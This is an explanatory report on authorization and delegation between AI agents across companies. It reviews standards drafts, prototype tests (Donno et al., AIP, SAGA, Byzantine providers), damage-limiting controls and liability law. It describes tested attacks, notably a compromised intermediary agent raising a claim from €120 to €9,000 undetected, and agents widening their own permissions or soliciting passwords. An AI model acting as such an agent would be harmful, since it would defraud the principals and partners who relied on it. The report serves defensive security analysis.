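### What suppliers can use now

| Stage | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Published standards | Token exchange, Rich Authorization Requests, key-bound tokens, verifiable credentials |
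| Approved by the IETF and awaiting publication in August 2026 | Identity and authorization chaining across companies |
| Working-group draft | The grant based on an identity provider that the receiver already trusts |
| Early drafts | Approval requested by the supplier, detailed records of delegation chains |
| Research or vendor designs | Macaroons, AIP, South and colleagues' framework, Provable Authority, InterSAGE, AGNTCY's task-bound profile |

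Published methods for delegating authority aren't necessarily widely used. Macaroons are well studied, for example, but Prakash recommends them mainly where all the verifiers trust one another. Prakash also cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic in which none of about 2,000 MCP servers required authentication. A server without authentication can't check delegated authority, though MCP has since tightened its authorization rules.

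Identity chaining is the most advanced of the new cross-company mechanisms. The IETF reports many implementations, including one in version 26.5 of the login software Keycloak. A supplier could use it with a regular customer today, but in a chain of three companies, the supplier would still have to trust the broker.

Several drafts try to improve the record of the delegation chain. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan et al., 2026) defines six versions, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose. An earlier text, hosted by the IETF (2026), lists A2A and MCP among the affected systems. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2026) proposes a signed record of each delegation, meant to prevent agents from gaining permissions along the way. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes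 a consistent way to name actors in different kinds of token.

Others are still working out what a solution should cover. *Cross-Domain AuthZ Information sharing for Agents* (Diaconu, Yannuzzi and colleagues, 2026) discusses how companies with separate login services could share authorization information. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (Reece, 2026) defines the principal as the human or other party ultimately accountable for an agent but deliberately proposes no mechanism. DeCock cites a count of more than 70 individual proposals before the IETF's OAuth group alone. Companies that adopt one now may find that their partners have chosen another.

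For the bearings, the supplier has two simpler options. It can call the pump maker on a number it found independently and ask someone with purchasing authority to confirm the order, or it can bill the broker, who knows the pump maker and can collect from it.

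## What have tests of multi-step delegation shown?

In published tests, software checked a delegation chain in a few milliseconds and caught nearly all tampering by outsiders, but it was much worse at catching tampering by a company inside the chain. In the test that has come closest to simulating a compromised participant, an intermediary with valid keys raised an authorized amount from €120 to €9,000 and passed every check.

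### A health claim passed between four programs

Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, built a small A2A workflow for reimbursing medical costs, using invented patient data. A client program starts the claim. The Patient Agent writes the authorization, which sets the maximum amount, beneficiary, insurance coverage, treatment and permitted action. The Hospital Agent validates the claim and passes it to the Insurance Agent, which makes the final decision. Like the bearing supplier, the Insurance Agent deals directly only with the last party in the chain but has to judge authority granted earlier in the chain.

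The researchers ran the same claim in four configurations, each of which adds a layer of protection to the one before:

| Configuration | What it adds | Median processing time | Message size |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing beyond the basic A2A workflow | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| C1 | Signed information about the current caller | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| C2 | Evidence of the original authorization, which travels down the whole chain | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
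| C3 | A new signature on every request | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

For C1 and C3, each party has its own signing key. C2 instead protects the evidence with HMAC, the keyed code that macaroons also use, and every component that creates or checks the evidence holds the same secret key.

### Fourteen of fifteen attacks rejected

The researchers then tampered with claims in 15 ways. They impersonated the sender once, altered other parts of the request three times, and changed five fields of the authorization, such as the amount, one at a time. Three more attacks interfered with the delegation path. In the last three, they reused an old request, reused an old authorization, and presented an expired one.

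The prototype rejected 14 of these. In the one it accepted, the researchers had expanded the Patient Agent's delegation to the Hospital Agent to include permission to approve the reimbursement, which is the insurer's job. The software checked that the chain listed the expected parties in the expected order and ended at the right place, but it did not compare the permissions at one step with those at the next. In the notation used for the bearings, a path could pass even if Sᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Sᵢ was false, so the prototype did not enforce attenuation.

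This test covered only the path check. In the full system, an outsider without the shared key could not have exploited the gap, because the altered evidence would have failed the HMAC check. But the result shows that a chain can name all the right companies and still give one of them too much authority.

The score of 14 out of 15 depends on which attacks the researchers chose. For example, five of them test the same protection on different fields. The researchers also repeated five attacks 100 times each. The prototype rejected all 500 attempts and accepted all 400 legitimate claims. Donno and colleagues acknowledge that these repetitions show that the software handles the same input consistently, but they can't be used to estimate how often it would catch other attacks.

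### How €120 became €9,000

In a separate test, the Hospital Agent was the attacker. It held its own signing key and the shared key, both needed for its normal work. It raised the originally authorized limit from €120 to €9,000, and the Insurance Agent accepted the claim after checking the request's signature, the caller, the evidence, the delegation path and its own application rules.

The cryptography worked as designed. A valid HMAC proves only that someone with the shared key produced the evidence. Any key holder can produce valid evidence for a different grant, so the HMAC can't prove that the original grant is unchanged. This means the authority was not origin-verifiable, as defined earlier.

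This weakness grows with the size of the group. If 50 companies share a key and each independently has a 1% chance of a break-in in a given year, the chance of at least one break-in that year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. A single intruder could then rewrite authorizations from any of the 50. Expelling the compromised company would also mean giving the other 49 a new key.

This test comes closest to an endpoint compromise. Most of the other attacks tested whether software detects a forged, altered or stale message, but here the attacker had everything a legitimate participant has. The Insurance Agent received a well-formed claim from a real partner, much as the New York Fed received well-formed orders from Bangladesh Bank. The test resembles the theft through C&M Software even more closely, because the Hospital Agent, like C&M, was an intermediary that misused someone else's authority. The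 Patient Agent, which had granted that authority, stayed honest.

Donno and colleagues suggest several remedies, including keeping the originator's signature on the grant all the way down the chain. The Hospital Agent then could not have changed the amount without the insurer noticing, but it could still have claimed the full €120 for a treatment that never took place.

### What the experiment left out

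The timings exclude all network traffic, and the experiment used no live language model. It therefore doesn't show whether a model at the insurer would have flagged €9,000 as an odd price for the treatment or accepted a plausible explanation from the hospital.

All four parties also knew the path in advance. In the bearings example, the buying agent finds a broker partway through the job, and the supplier must then judge a chain it has never seen. The supplier could not check the chain against a list of expected participants, because nobody could have written that list beforehand.

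The researchers set up the keys themselves and did not test how to replace or revoke them, so the experiment cannot show how long a hijacked hospital could have kept sending claims after someone discovered the hijacking. To prevent reuse, each agent kept a list of used requests and authorizations in memory, but lost it on restart. An insurer with several servers would need a permanent list that all of them share, and Donno and colleagues make no claims about how their design would behave in that case.

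### Designs that protect the original grant

The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) uses signed blocks that are meant to prevent both the rewriting and the widening that the reimbursement prototype allowed. Prakash tried 100 times to widen permissions by adding tools, raising the budget or extending the expiry date. The Python and Rust versions of the software both rejected every attempt.

A larger test consisted of 600 attempts, 100 in each of six categories. AIP rejected all 600, while ordinary signed tokens stopped 400 and a system without authentication stopped none. Ordinary tokens missed the two categories in which an agent delegated more times than allowed or without giving a reason. But they have no rules on either point, so this comparison mainly shows that AIP has more rules. A comparison with a full OAuth system, which Prakash lists as future work, would have been more informative.

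AIP relies on the verifier to carry out the checks properly, and it does not protect an identity whose private key an attacker holds. An intruder with the broker's key could still order only what the buying agent had allowed, up to $2,000 of bearings, but an intruder with the key that signed the first block could set the limits.

Prakash ran all the tests on one computer and has not yet tested A2A delegation between real companies. The tests also did not cover revocation. AIP relies mainly on tokens that expire within an hour. A company may publish a list of cancelled keys, but the existing software does not enforce it.

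Lineage, which Stefanescu and Aciobanitei published in *IEEE Access* in 2026, extends User-Managed Access, a standard built on OAuth. According to Donno and colleagues, the server that holds the requested resource controls the delegation chain and ensures that permissions never grow. In the bearings example, the supplier would presumably control the chain, leaving the broker less opportunity to misstate it. The supplier would still have to know that the first grant came from the pump maker.

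Donno and colleagues describe Lineage's design but give no test results for it, and they leave it out of their comparison of seven approaches. Of those seven, they say only their own prototype and a system called SAGA have been fully evaluated on A2A.

### SAGA's limits on a hijacked agent

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) relies on a central service called the Provider. Users register their agents there and state which other agents may contact them. If the broker's agent wants to reach the supplier's agent, the Provider checks the supplier's policy and hands over a one-time key. The supplier's agent then issues a token that expires after a set time or a set number of requests.

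SAGA controls contact between two agents but does not pass authority along a chain of agents. The supplier would learn that the broker's agent may contact it, but not whether the pump maker approved the order.

Syros and colleagues, who presented SAGA at the NDSS security conference in 2026, tested it against eight kinds of attack. SAGA blocked seven, including attempts to use another agent's token and to contact an agent whose policy did not allow it. In the eighth, a malicious agent presented a valid token and had access until the token expired, as the design permits. The researchers counted all eight attacks as mitigated. That is reasonable if limiting the damage counts as mitigation, but the eighth is the attack most like the bank thefts.

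The limit would help somewhat. If each token were good for ten requests, a hijacked agent would need four tokens to send 35 orders, and the supplier could block it before it got the second, third or fourth. But the limit wouldn't stop a single order for 4,000 bearings.

Syros and colleagues also used the automated tools Verifpal and ProVerif to prove that SAGA authenticates agents and keeps their communication secret. The proofs hold even if an adversary can intercept and compose any message, as long as the cryptography is sound. They do not cover a thief who logs in as a legitimate user, because SAGA assumes that users' credentials are safe. SAGA also assumes that users trust each other and that the Provider follows the rules, and it is not designed to stop text that misleads an agent's language model.

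### When the central service is compromised

Two of SAGA's designers later dropped the assumption that the Provider is honest. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) assumes that an attacker controls some of the Provider's components. The attacker could admit users without checking their identity, extract private data and let agents communicate against their owners' policies. A compromised Provider could also ignore an owner's request to shut down a rogue agent.

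SAGA's plan for running several copies of the Provider did not prevent this, because it was meant for copies that crash and not for copies that give false answers. Laws and colleagues built and measured three main defences:

| Defence | How it works | Share of SAGA's original throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among copies | Enough copies must approve each operation to outvote the false ones | About 1% |
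| Monitoring | Software looks for misconduct in the Provider's logs | About 95% |
| Auditing | Agents send test requests and check the answers | About 85% |

These figures are for the most common kind of request. Agreement among copies gives the strongest protection, because a false answer from a compromised copy never takes effect. Monitoring and auditing add far less overhead, but they detect misconduct only after it has begun and cover most but not all kinds of attack. Laws and colleagues also propose a mixed system that reserves agreement among copies for the most privileged agents, with delays that can be as low as twice SAGA's.

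This is the more relevant result for companies that share a registry, because the registry could expose them all, as C&M Software exposed its clients.

### What the checks cost

Checking a signature takes very little time. In Donno and colleagues' full configuration, the median was 5.11 ms, and 95% of runs took 13.2 ms or less. The median time to reject a bad request was under 2 ms for each of the five attacks they timed. The evidence of the original authorization made up about half of the 3.87 kB message.

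AIP was faster, though it was tested on different hardware. Verifying a chain of five delegations took 0.45 ms in Python and 0.75 ms in Rust, and each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes to the token. Prakash also timed ten runs in which one agent delegated a task to another, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model. AIP accounted for 2.35 ms of the average 2.75-second run, or 0.086%.

SAGA needs up to 7 ms of cryptographic work per token, plus a trip to the Provider. If R is the time for that trip, t the cryptographic work and Q the number of requests each token allows, the total extra time for m requests is

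(R + t) × ⌈m/Q⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 100 requests, tokens of ten require ten trips to the Provider, while tokens of 50 require only two. The saving has a price, since a hijacked agent could then send up to 50 requests before it had to go back. With agents in Asia and Europe, a Provider in the western United States and tokens of ten, Syros and colleagues put the extra time at 0.165 seconds. The fastest of their three tasks, preparing an expense report from emails, took about 28 seconds.

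These figures cover different operations on different machines, so they cannot be used to rank the designs. But they are all small compared with the time a language model takes to respond, so speed is a poor reason for a supplier to skip the checks. The larger burdens are probably the ones nobody measured, such as managing keys across many companies and agreeing on what each permission means.

### Did anyone test a compromised organization?

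| Test | Who misbehaved | Who or what had to be trustworthy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donno and colleagues, main tests | Mostly someone without the necessary keys | Every holder of the shared key | 14 of 15 attacks rejected |
| Donno and colleagues, separate test | The Hospital Agent, with valid keys | The same, which the Hospital Agent was not | €9,000 claim accepted |
| Prakash | Agents that exceeded, forged or reused tokens | The verifier, and whoever signs the first block | All 600 attempts rejected |
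| Syros and colleagues | Malicious or hijacked agents | The Provider and users' credentials | Seven attacks blocked, one limited |
| Laws and colleagues | Part of the Provider | Most of the Provider's copies | Attacks worked on SAGA, and the defences differed in strength and cost |

None of these tests gave an attacker control of a whole organization. The Hospital Agent was a single program with two keys. An intruder in a real hospital might also control the login service that issues credentials, the account of the person who answers the insurer's questions and, as at Bangladesh Bank, the records staff would use to spot a false claim.

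The tests also used permissions that software can easily compare, such as amounts and tool names. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a 2026 review, treats as unsettled how to describe a task precisely enough for machines and clearly enough for users. It calls the broader agreement on preserving and narrowing delegation chains a "shared design intuition among a small number of early sources".

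A more realistic test would connect several companies' agents over a real network and give an attacker one company's keys, logs and staff accounts. Researchers could then measure how much the other companies lost before noticing the attack, and how long they took to cut off the compromised company.

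## What limits the damage when the original principal is compromised?

When an intruder makes the original grant, everything in the delegation chain is genuine, but the principal didn't intend it. The loss then depends on limits the intruder can't change, how long the receiver waits before an action becomes final, and how quickly other companies hear about the break-in. Some companies already offer such controls for agents on their own platforms, but most controls that work between companies are still proposals or drafts.

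Suppose an intruder takes over the purchasing manager's account at the pump maker, authorizes the buying agent to spend $5,000 on parts, and has the bearings sent to a rented warehouse. The order goes through the broker as before, and the supplier will find nothing wrong with any signature, transfer or limit. Even with origin-verifiable authority, the supplier can only trace the order back to the manager's account.

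Limits inside the grant don't help much either. An AP2 mandate can restrict the amount and the payee, but here the intruder chooses the restrictions. A useful limit has to be controlled by someone else, such as the supplier, a bank or a second person at the pump maker.

### How much can the intruder take?

Suppose the pump maker has accounts with n suppliers. Each accepts orders of up to L dollars a day and waits h days before shipping. The intruder starts ordering, and t days later every supplier has heard about the break-in and cancelled whatever it has not yet shipped. If t is greater than h, the loss is at most about

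n × L × (t − h)

and otherwise the suppliers lose nothing. With four suppliers, a daily limit of $5,000, a one-day wait and three days to raise the alarm, the intruder can take about $40,000. A three-day wait would save all of it, and halving the daily limit would save half.

Each supplier can set its own L and h, but none of them can see n. If the intruder orders from 40 suppliers, the loss rises to $400,000, while each supplier sees one customer staying within its limit.

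### Caps, approved recipients and delays

Robinhood, a US brokerage, offers accounts for AI agents with several of these protections. According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, it keeps the agent's money in a separate account, lets the customer set hard spending limits and provides a button that shuts the agent off. Because the customer sets the limits, an intruder with the customer's login might be able to raise them. A provider could guard against this by applying reductions immediately and delaying increases by a day.

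A special cap for agents also requires the bank to know that an agent is acting. Chris Ward, who heads enterprise payments at the US bank Truist, built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that Truist's systems would distinguish their activity from Ward's own. Companies' treasury systems are further ahead, because they already give software limited, logged authority to move money.

A list of approved delivery addresses would stop the order to the rented warehouse. It wouldn't delay regular orders, but the supplier would have to check each new address with someone at the pump maker. The list wouldn't stop an intruder who only wanted to cause trouble by sending 4,000 bearings to the main plant.

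Delaying a transaction gives people time to notice a compromise. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, proposes "clearance periods" during which a principal can still stop a transaction. A2A has no standard way to impose one. Delays also hold up legitimate orders, so a pump maker that needs bearings by Friday may have to stop production. Data can't be recalled after its release, so the delay has to come before the agent sends any.

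The delay has to last longer than it takes to reach someone who can act. In the Bangladesh Bank theft, the relevant staff at the New York Fed did not return to work until about 90 hours after the first payment, so a two-day hold would have expired over the weekend.

### Confirmation and independent records

The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, has drafted a common format for handling approvals. In its example, an agent tries to pay a vendor more than a set amount. The company's policy software sends the agent a notice that the payment needs approval, along with a reference for the pending request. The payment goes ahead only after a manager approves it through the company's usual process and the software then checks the rules again.

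This is a form of out-of-band confirmation, but the company that pays runs all of it. If the intruder controls the manager's account, the approval may come from the intruder too. This protects the supplier only if a second person has to approve from a device and login the intruder doesn't control. The supplier also needs some reason to believe the pump maker enforces this.

Checking independent records each day, such as the supplier's own list of orders, takes almost no time. Reid and colleagues suggest going further with a shared log that no participant can alter unnoticed, in which each company signs the record of its own agents' actions. They point out that by signing, a company vouches for the record's accuracy but doesn't prove that the action happened. The log would record the false order as the pump maker's own, so a person would still have to recognize it as false.

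### Cutting off a hijacked account

Once the pump maker's security staff discover the break-in, they can cancel the manager's authority in their own systems, but this helps only if other companies' software acts on the cancellation. Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorizes its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then realizes during several days of negotiation that it meant $10,000. The company corrects the limit, but the agent checked its authority only once, at the start, and closes a deal above the new limit. A cancellation after a break-in could fail the same way unless the agent or the seller checks the authority again just before committing.

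CAEP, the standard for notifying other companies of a cancellation, is one of the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals standards. Three of these became final in September 2025, and nine participants, including Google, IBM and Okta, had shown implementations at an industry meeting that year, according to Biometric Update. The more detailed CAEP profile was due for a vote in autumn 2026 but is late. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), the working group decided on September 15 to revise the profile and repeat the 15-day and 60-day reviews, which could not have ended before late November.

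Olivier, who co-chairs the foundation's authorization group and helped found Cerbos, a company that sells authorization software, describes how the pieces would fit together. Shared Signals would report a compromised account, policy software would use that report to decide whether to allow each action, and Transaction Tokens would pass the decision between services inside an application. Only Shared Signals would send the report from the pump maker to the supplier.

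Automatic notices fail if the intruder also controls the system that sends them. Each company therefore needs a phone number, stored outside the agents' systems, for someone at the other company who can stop work at any hour. FINOS's *Multi-Agent Trust Boundary Violations*, part of an open-source risk framework for financial firms, warns that a compromise spreading between agents calls for a coordinated response across several systems. Reid and colleagues recommend agreeing on a joint response plan before any incident, although their advice is specifically about data leaks.

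| Control | Who has to run it | Cost in speed | Use with agents today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on amount and rate | The supplier, bank or payment provider | None below the cap | Available, for example at Robinhood |
| Approved recipients | The supplier, bank or payment provider | A check for each new recipient | AP2 can restrict payees, but within the user's own grant |
| Delay before an action is final | The supplier or a marketplace | The full delay on every order it covers | Proposed by Reid and colleagues |
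| Out-of-band confirmation | The receiver, with a second person at the sender | Minutes to days | Some tools, with a common format in draft |
| Records outside the sender's control | The receiver or a shared log | Almost none | A2A lets clients list their tasks; the shared log is a proposal |
| Revocation | The sender's security staff and every receiver | A short check before each action | Available on single platforms, patchy between companies |
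| Emergency contacts | Every company | None until someone calls | Left to each pair of companies |

### Too many requests for approval

People review approval requests less carefully as the requests become more frequent. In August 2026, NIST's blog post on agent identity, *Back to the Future*, warned of "consent fatigue", in which people get used to clicking "allow" to keep the work moving because agents ask too often. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, an OpenID Foundation white paper by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, had already listed the problem as unsolved.

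If a careful check takes three minutes, 20 approvals take an hour and 160 take an eight-hour working day. A company that requires approval for everything will therefore either make its agents wait for managers or have managers approve requests without checking them carefully.

A threshold, as in the OpenID Foundation's example, reduces the number of requests. But many small orders can pass below it, like the transfers in Mexico, so the threshold should also apply to the total over a day or week. NIST also mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a planned set of actions together. This would save the manager time, but one approval from a hijacked account would cover the whole plan.

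Requests for input can also create new compromises. NIST warns that an agent may use them to ask for a person's password and then act as that person. MCP supports such requests, but its documentation tells developers not to use them for sensitive information.

Human approval is most useful when an action is rare and either large or hard to reverse, and when the approver is not the person who granted the authority. Software can enforce caps and recipient lists on all other actions without the fatigue that affects human approvers.

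### Gradient Institute's three tiers

Reid and colleagues sort deployments of AI agents by how much common governance the agents share:

- **Singular governance:** one organization controls every agent and can change or stop any of them.
- **Federated governance:** several organizations deploy agents in a shared environment under agreed rules, and none controls the whole.
- **Open environments:** agents meet through public infrastructure with no central authority.

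The pump maker and a regular supplier with a standing contract belong in the federated tier. If the buying agent finds an unknown supplier on the web, the two companies are in an open environment, where the pump maker may have no agreement to rely on.

Two of the nine risk factors that the framework lists for the federated tier closely match the payment thefts. The first is that each company's logs and monitoring stop at its own boundary. The second is that once an action crosses that boundary, the company that started it can't reverse it alone. Another risk is that companies read the same data differently. In the framework's example, a buyer orders 18 bags of coffee for March 7, and the supplier prepares 18 crates for July 3. A signed limit on quantity doesn't work if the two sides count in different units.

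Reid and colleagues divide the controls between the organizations that deploy agents and the framework they share. The shared framework has an agreement, which binds the organizations, and an infrastructure, which their agents use:

| Problem | Each organization | The agreement | The shared infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent commits its company to an unwanted deal | A person reviews major commitments | Common definitions of terms such as "authorise payment" | Both agents restate the terms, and principals get time to object |
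| Malicious instructions spread between agents | Filters messages and keeps permissions small | Joint tests with a deliberately compromised agent | Monitored channels and tags showing where data came from |
| Nobody can reconstruct what happened | Logs its own agents' actions | – | Verifiable identities, signed records and a shared log |
| A harmful pattern is visible only across companies | Monitors its own agents | Mandatory incident reports | Monitoring across all participants and automatic pauses |
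| Confidential data reaches another company | Separates customers' data and filters what goes out | A map of data flows and a joint response plan | – |

The last two columns contain most of what would help against a hijacked partner. A supplier can restrict its own agents, but it can't see that 40 other suppliers have received similar orders.

The framework offers a set of controls, and Reid and colleagues leave each organization to choose among them according to its risks and costs. They do not measure how well the controls work, and they exclude failures in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules. They consider compromised agents, but their discussion of unwanted deals concerns errors and misunderstandings, so someone still has to test whether the same controls limit the damage when an intruder takes over a principal's account.

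There may be little experience yet on which to test these limits. In their consultations with industry in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that companies rarely connected agents with one another by design. Walmart, for example, uses agents to negotiate with suppliers, but people still negotiate for the suppliers. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) is more optimistic, reporting that A2A is in production in supply chains and financial services. However, the foundation promotes A2A, and its most detailed examples are phone assistants that pass tasks to apps.

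### What standards bodies and regulators have issued

NIST has issued questions and advice on agent identity but no binding rules. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked how companies should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST added a blog post in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), and plans to publish further guidance from the project.

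In September, NIST (2026) also finalized guidelines on protecting access tokens. The guidelines are for US government agencies and cloud providers, and cover issuing, checking and revoking tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). A supplier could apply them to its customers' agents but is not required to.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) comes closer to an emergency plan. Its ten voluntary practices include shutting down unwanted activity, coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government. They are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The definition of a "control incident" covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to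 take, so it would exclude an order that an intruder placed through the manager's account.

The Agentic AI Foundation has set up seven working groups, including ones on identity and trust, agentic commerce, and security and privacy. They make proposals to the foundation's governing board and technical committee. The OpenID Foundation writes standards, but its community group on AI identity has to leave protocols to other working groups, according to the foundation's *Artificial Intelligence Identity Management Community Group*.

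Financial regulators are at an earlier stage. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority will consider whether agentic payments need new rules, according to Payment Expert's *FCA eyes rule change as agentic AI comes to payments* (2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, considers secure consent one of the biggest issues, especially when it covers several transactions.

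The IMF's *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (2026) describes a tension between agents, whose decisions are probabilistic, and payment systems, which authorize and settle payments by fixed rules. According to Payment Expert (2026), the paper favors keeping the payment infrastructure rule-based even as agents become more autonomous. That fits the case for caps and delays, which work the same way however persuasive an agent's request is.

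### Who could play SWIFT's part?

No single organization does for AI agents what SWIFT and central banks do for payments. The Agentic AI Foundation does not carry A2A messages, so it has no traffic to monitor or block.

A central operator could count orders across all suppliers and so cap the total loss, not just the loss at each supplier. The pump maker would also need to report a break-in only once. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes a global layer that would revoke an agent's access consistently across different protocols. An operator could also make security rules and emergency contacts a condition of membership, which a published specification can't do.

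The same reach would make a compromised operator dangerous. An intruder could approve false orders or suppress warnings for every member at once. The strongest defence that Laws and colleagues tested against a compromised central service cut the service's throughput to about 1%. An operator that counted everyone's orders would also learn who buys what from whom, which competitors may not want to share.

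Another obstacle is that agents' work varies too much for a single set of limits, delays and approvals to suit every company. Companies could also leave a restrictive network and let their agents talk directly.

National law is a further complication. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) notes that agentic payments cross borders while the rules governing them apply only within a jurisdiction. Cooperation between regulators might help, and the Bank of England is giving priority to work with international standard-setters on sound AI practices in finance, according to Mondaq (2026).

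The Agentic AI Foundation argues that A2A's 150-plus partner organizations, some of them direct competitors, will stay together only if none of them controls the project. This is a good argument against letting Google or another large vendor become the operator, but a weaker one against an operator owned by its users, as SWIFT is.

Central control is easiest to justify for payments, because banks and card networks already stand between many buyers and sellers. Meena Athinathan, who leads banking at the consulting firm Cognizant, wants banks to route agents through a controlled "choke point" until regulators set rules. Shaping Tomorrow's *Know Your Agent* (2026) predicts that Mastercard and Visa will set their own authentication and dispute rules before regulators catch up. It also reports that Bank of England staff have raised the question of a central authority.

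For goods and data, marketplaces and software platforms are more likely candidates, each for its own customers. Salesforce, for example, helped revoke Drift's tokens. Companies that deal directly could share a smaller service that keeps emergency contacts and forwards cancellation notices. It would know which companies deal with each other but would not need to see their orders.

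## Who bears the loss when an authenticated instruction was never authorized?

When an intruder sends a false bank transfer from a US company's systems, the company usually bears the loss if its bank followed an agreed and reasonable procedure for checking orders. Courts have not resolved whether SWIFT authentication alone is reasonable, because the parties settled the main lawsuit on the question. Different rules apply when an agent orders goods, and the supplier may bear the loss at first.

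### The US rule for bank transfers

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, governs most business transfers through US banks. The starting point favors the customer. If a bank pays out on an order its customer never authorized, the bank bears the loss. The bank can escape this under section 4A-202, which New York publishes as New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025). Together with section 4A-203, it leads to three questions:

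1. Did the customer authorize the order, or does the law of agency bind the customer to it? If so, the customer pays.
2. If not, had the two agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and can the bank prove that it followed the procedure in good faith? If not, the bank pays.
3. If so, can the customer prove that the breach did not come through its own people or systems? If it can, the bank pays. Otherwise the customer does.

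The third question decides who bears the loss in most endpoint compromises. Under section 4A-203, in New York State Senate's *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders*, the customer must rule out three kinds of culprit: anyone it ever entrusted with payment duties, anyone who gained access to its transmitting equipment, and anyone who got the means of breaching the procedure from a source it controlled. This applies regardless of "whether the customer was at fault", so a bank that an intruder entered despite excellent security is in the same position as a careless one.

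A dishonest employee with payment duties clearly falls within this rule. An outside company that connects the customer to a payment network probably does too. The customer can shift the loss by proving, for example, that the breach happened at the receiving bank.

A customer whose own systems failed therefore has to win on the second question, whether the bank's security procedure was commercially reasonable. A court considers the customer's wishes, the alternatives the bank offered, what similar banks and customers use, and the "size, type, and frequency" of the customer's normal orders. *Payment Fraud Schemes* (Hytken, 2026), a guide for lawyers, notes that the procedure need not be the best available. But in *Patco v. People's United Bank* (2012), a federal appeals court found a bank's procedure unreasonable after the bank let through a construction company's payments that its own software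 had flagged as high-risk.

Customers can also protect themselves in advance by giving the bank a recorded instruction that restricts which orders it may accept. A bank that ignores the instruction loses its protection, as long as the instruction does not violate the bank's agreement with the customer and arrives in time for the bank to act on it. Bangladesh Bank could have used such an instruction to rule out payments to individuals. A customer that refuses a reasonable procedure, chooses a weaker one and agrees on record to be bound by it will bear the loss if the bank follows the weaker one.

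### Banco del Austro v. Wells Fargo

Banco del Austro sued Wells Fargo over the $12 million that Wells Fargo paid out in 2015 on false SWIFT requests. The banks' contract named SWIFT authentication as the security procedure, and Banco del Austro did not claim that Wells Fargo had skipped it.

Banco del Austro argued instead that the contract required more. It said that a clause applying US and New York law brought in "know your customer" policies against fraud, and it pointed to a July 2014 letter in which Wells Fargo described its program against financial crime. In *Banco Del Austro, S.A., v. Wells Fargo Bank, N.A*, Kaplan (2016) rejected both points because the contract set out the procedure explicitly and stated that it was the entire agreement. The judge dismissed the breach of contract claim. The negligence claim failed as well, because Article 4A already determines who bears such losses.

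Kaplan let the Article 4A claim proceed because he could not rule at that stage that SWIFT authentication, "with nothing more", was reasonable for this relationship. A bank could also follow the procedure without acting in good faith, which requires both honesty and reasonable standards of fair dealing. Answering both questions required evidence about how secure SWIFT was and what the two banks could reasonably expect of each other.

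Banco del Austro then asked for every SWIFT payment order it had sent to Wells Fargo, hoping to show that the false ones didn't fit its normal pattern. The law firm Freshfields, in *The future of wire transfers depends on... a US discovery dispute?*, worried that this approach would oblige banks to keep reassessing a procedure after the customer had agreed to it, making transfers less certain. But the statute refers to orders "normally issued by the customer", which is hard to judge without looking at what the customer sends. The court denied the request because the motion ran to 30 pages and the judge's limit was four, though Banco del Austro could file a shorter one.

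Freshfields' *The law of wire transfers versus indemnification clauses* describes another of Wells Fargo's defenses, that Banco del Austro had promised to cover losses resulting from its own failings and would therefore have to return any refund. Banco del Austro replied that a contract cannot change how Article 4A allocates the loss. The statute's wording supports this reply, because it allows a bank to accept more of the loss by agreement but contains no similar general permission for the customer.

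According to Freshfields' *Who pays for SWIFT hacks?*, the banks argued their final motions under seal and then settled, so no court decided who pays.

The New York Fed had a stake in who bore the loss. When it asked the Philippine central bank to help recover Bangladesh Bank's money, it wrote that it had used a "commercially reasonable security procedure", which Freshfields pointed out is the statute's term. Bangladesh Bank had threatened to sue the Fed but had not done so by July 2016. In court, the Fed could have argued that banks everywhere relied on SWIFT authentication. Bangladesh Bank could have answered that the Fed knew the bank's normal orders, which were few and never paid individuals.

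### Bangladesh Bank and RCBC

Bangladesh Bank instead pursued RCBC, the Philippine bank that received the $81 million. It alleges that RCBC took part in the theft, which RCBC denies. The case does not depend on Article 4A. After a federal court dismissed the first suit, Bangladesh Bank filed another in New York state court on May 27, 2020, with claims that included fraud, conspiracy and the return of stolen money, according to InsiderPH's *RCBC appeal denied*.

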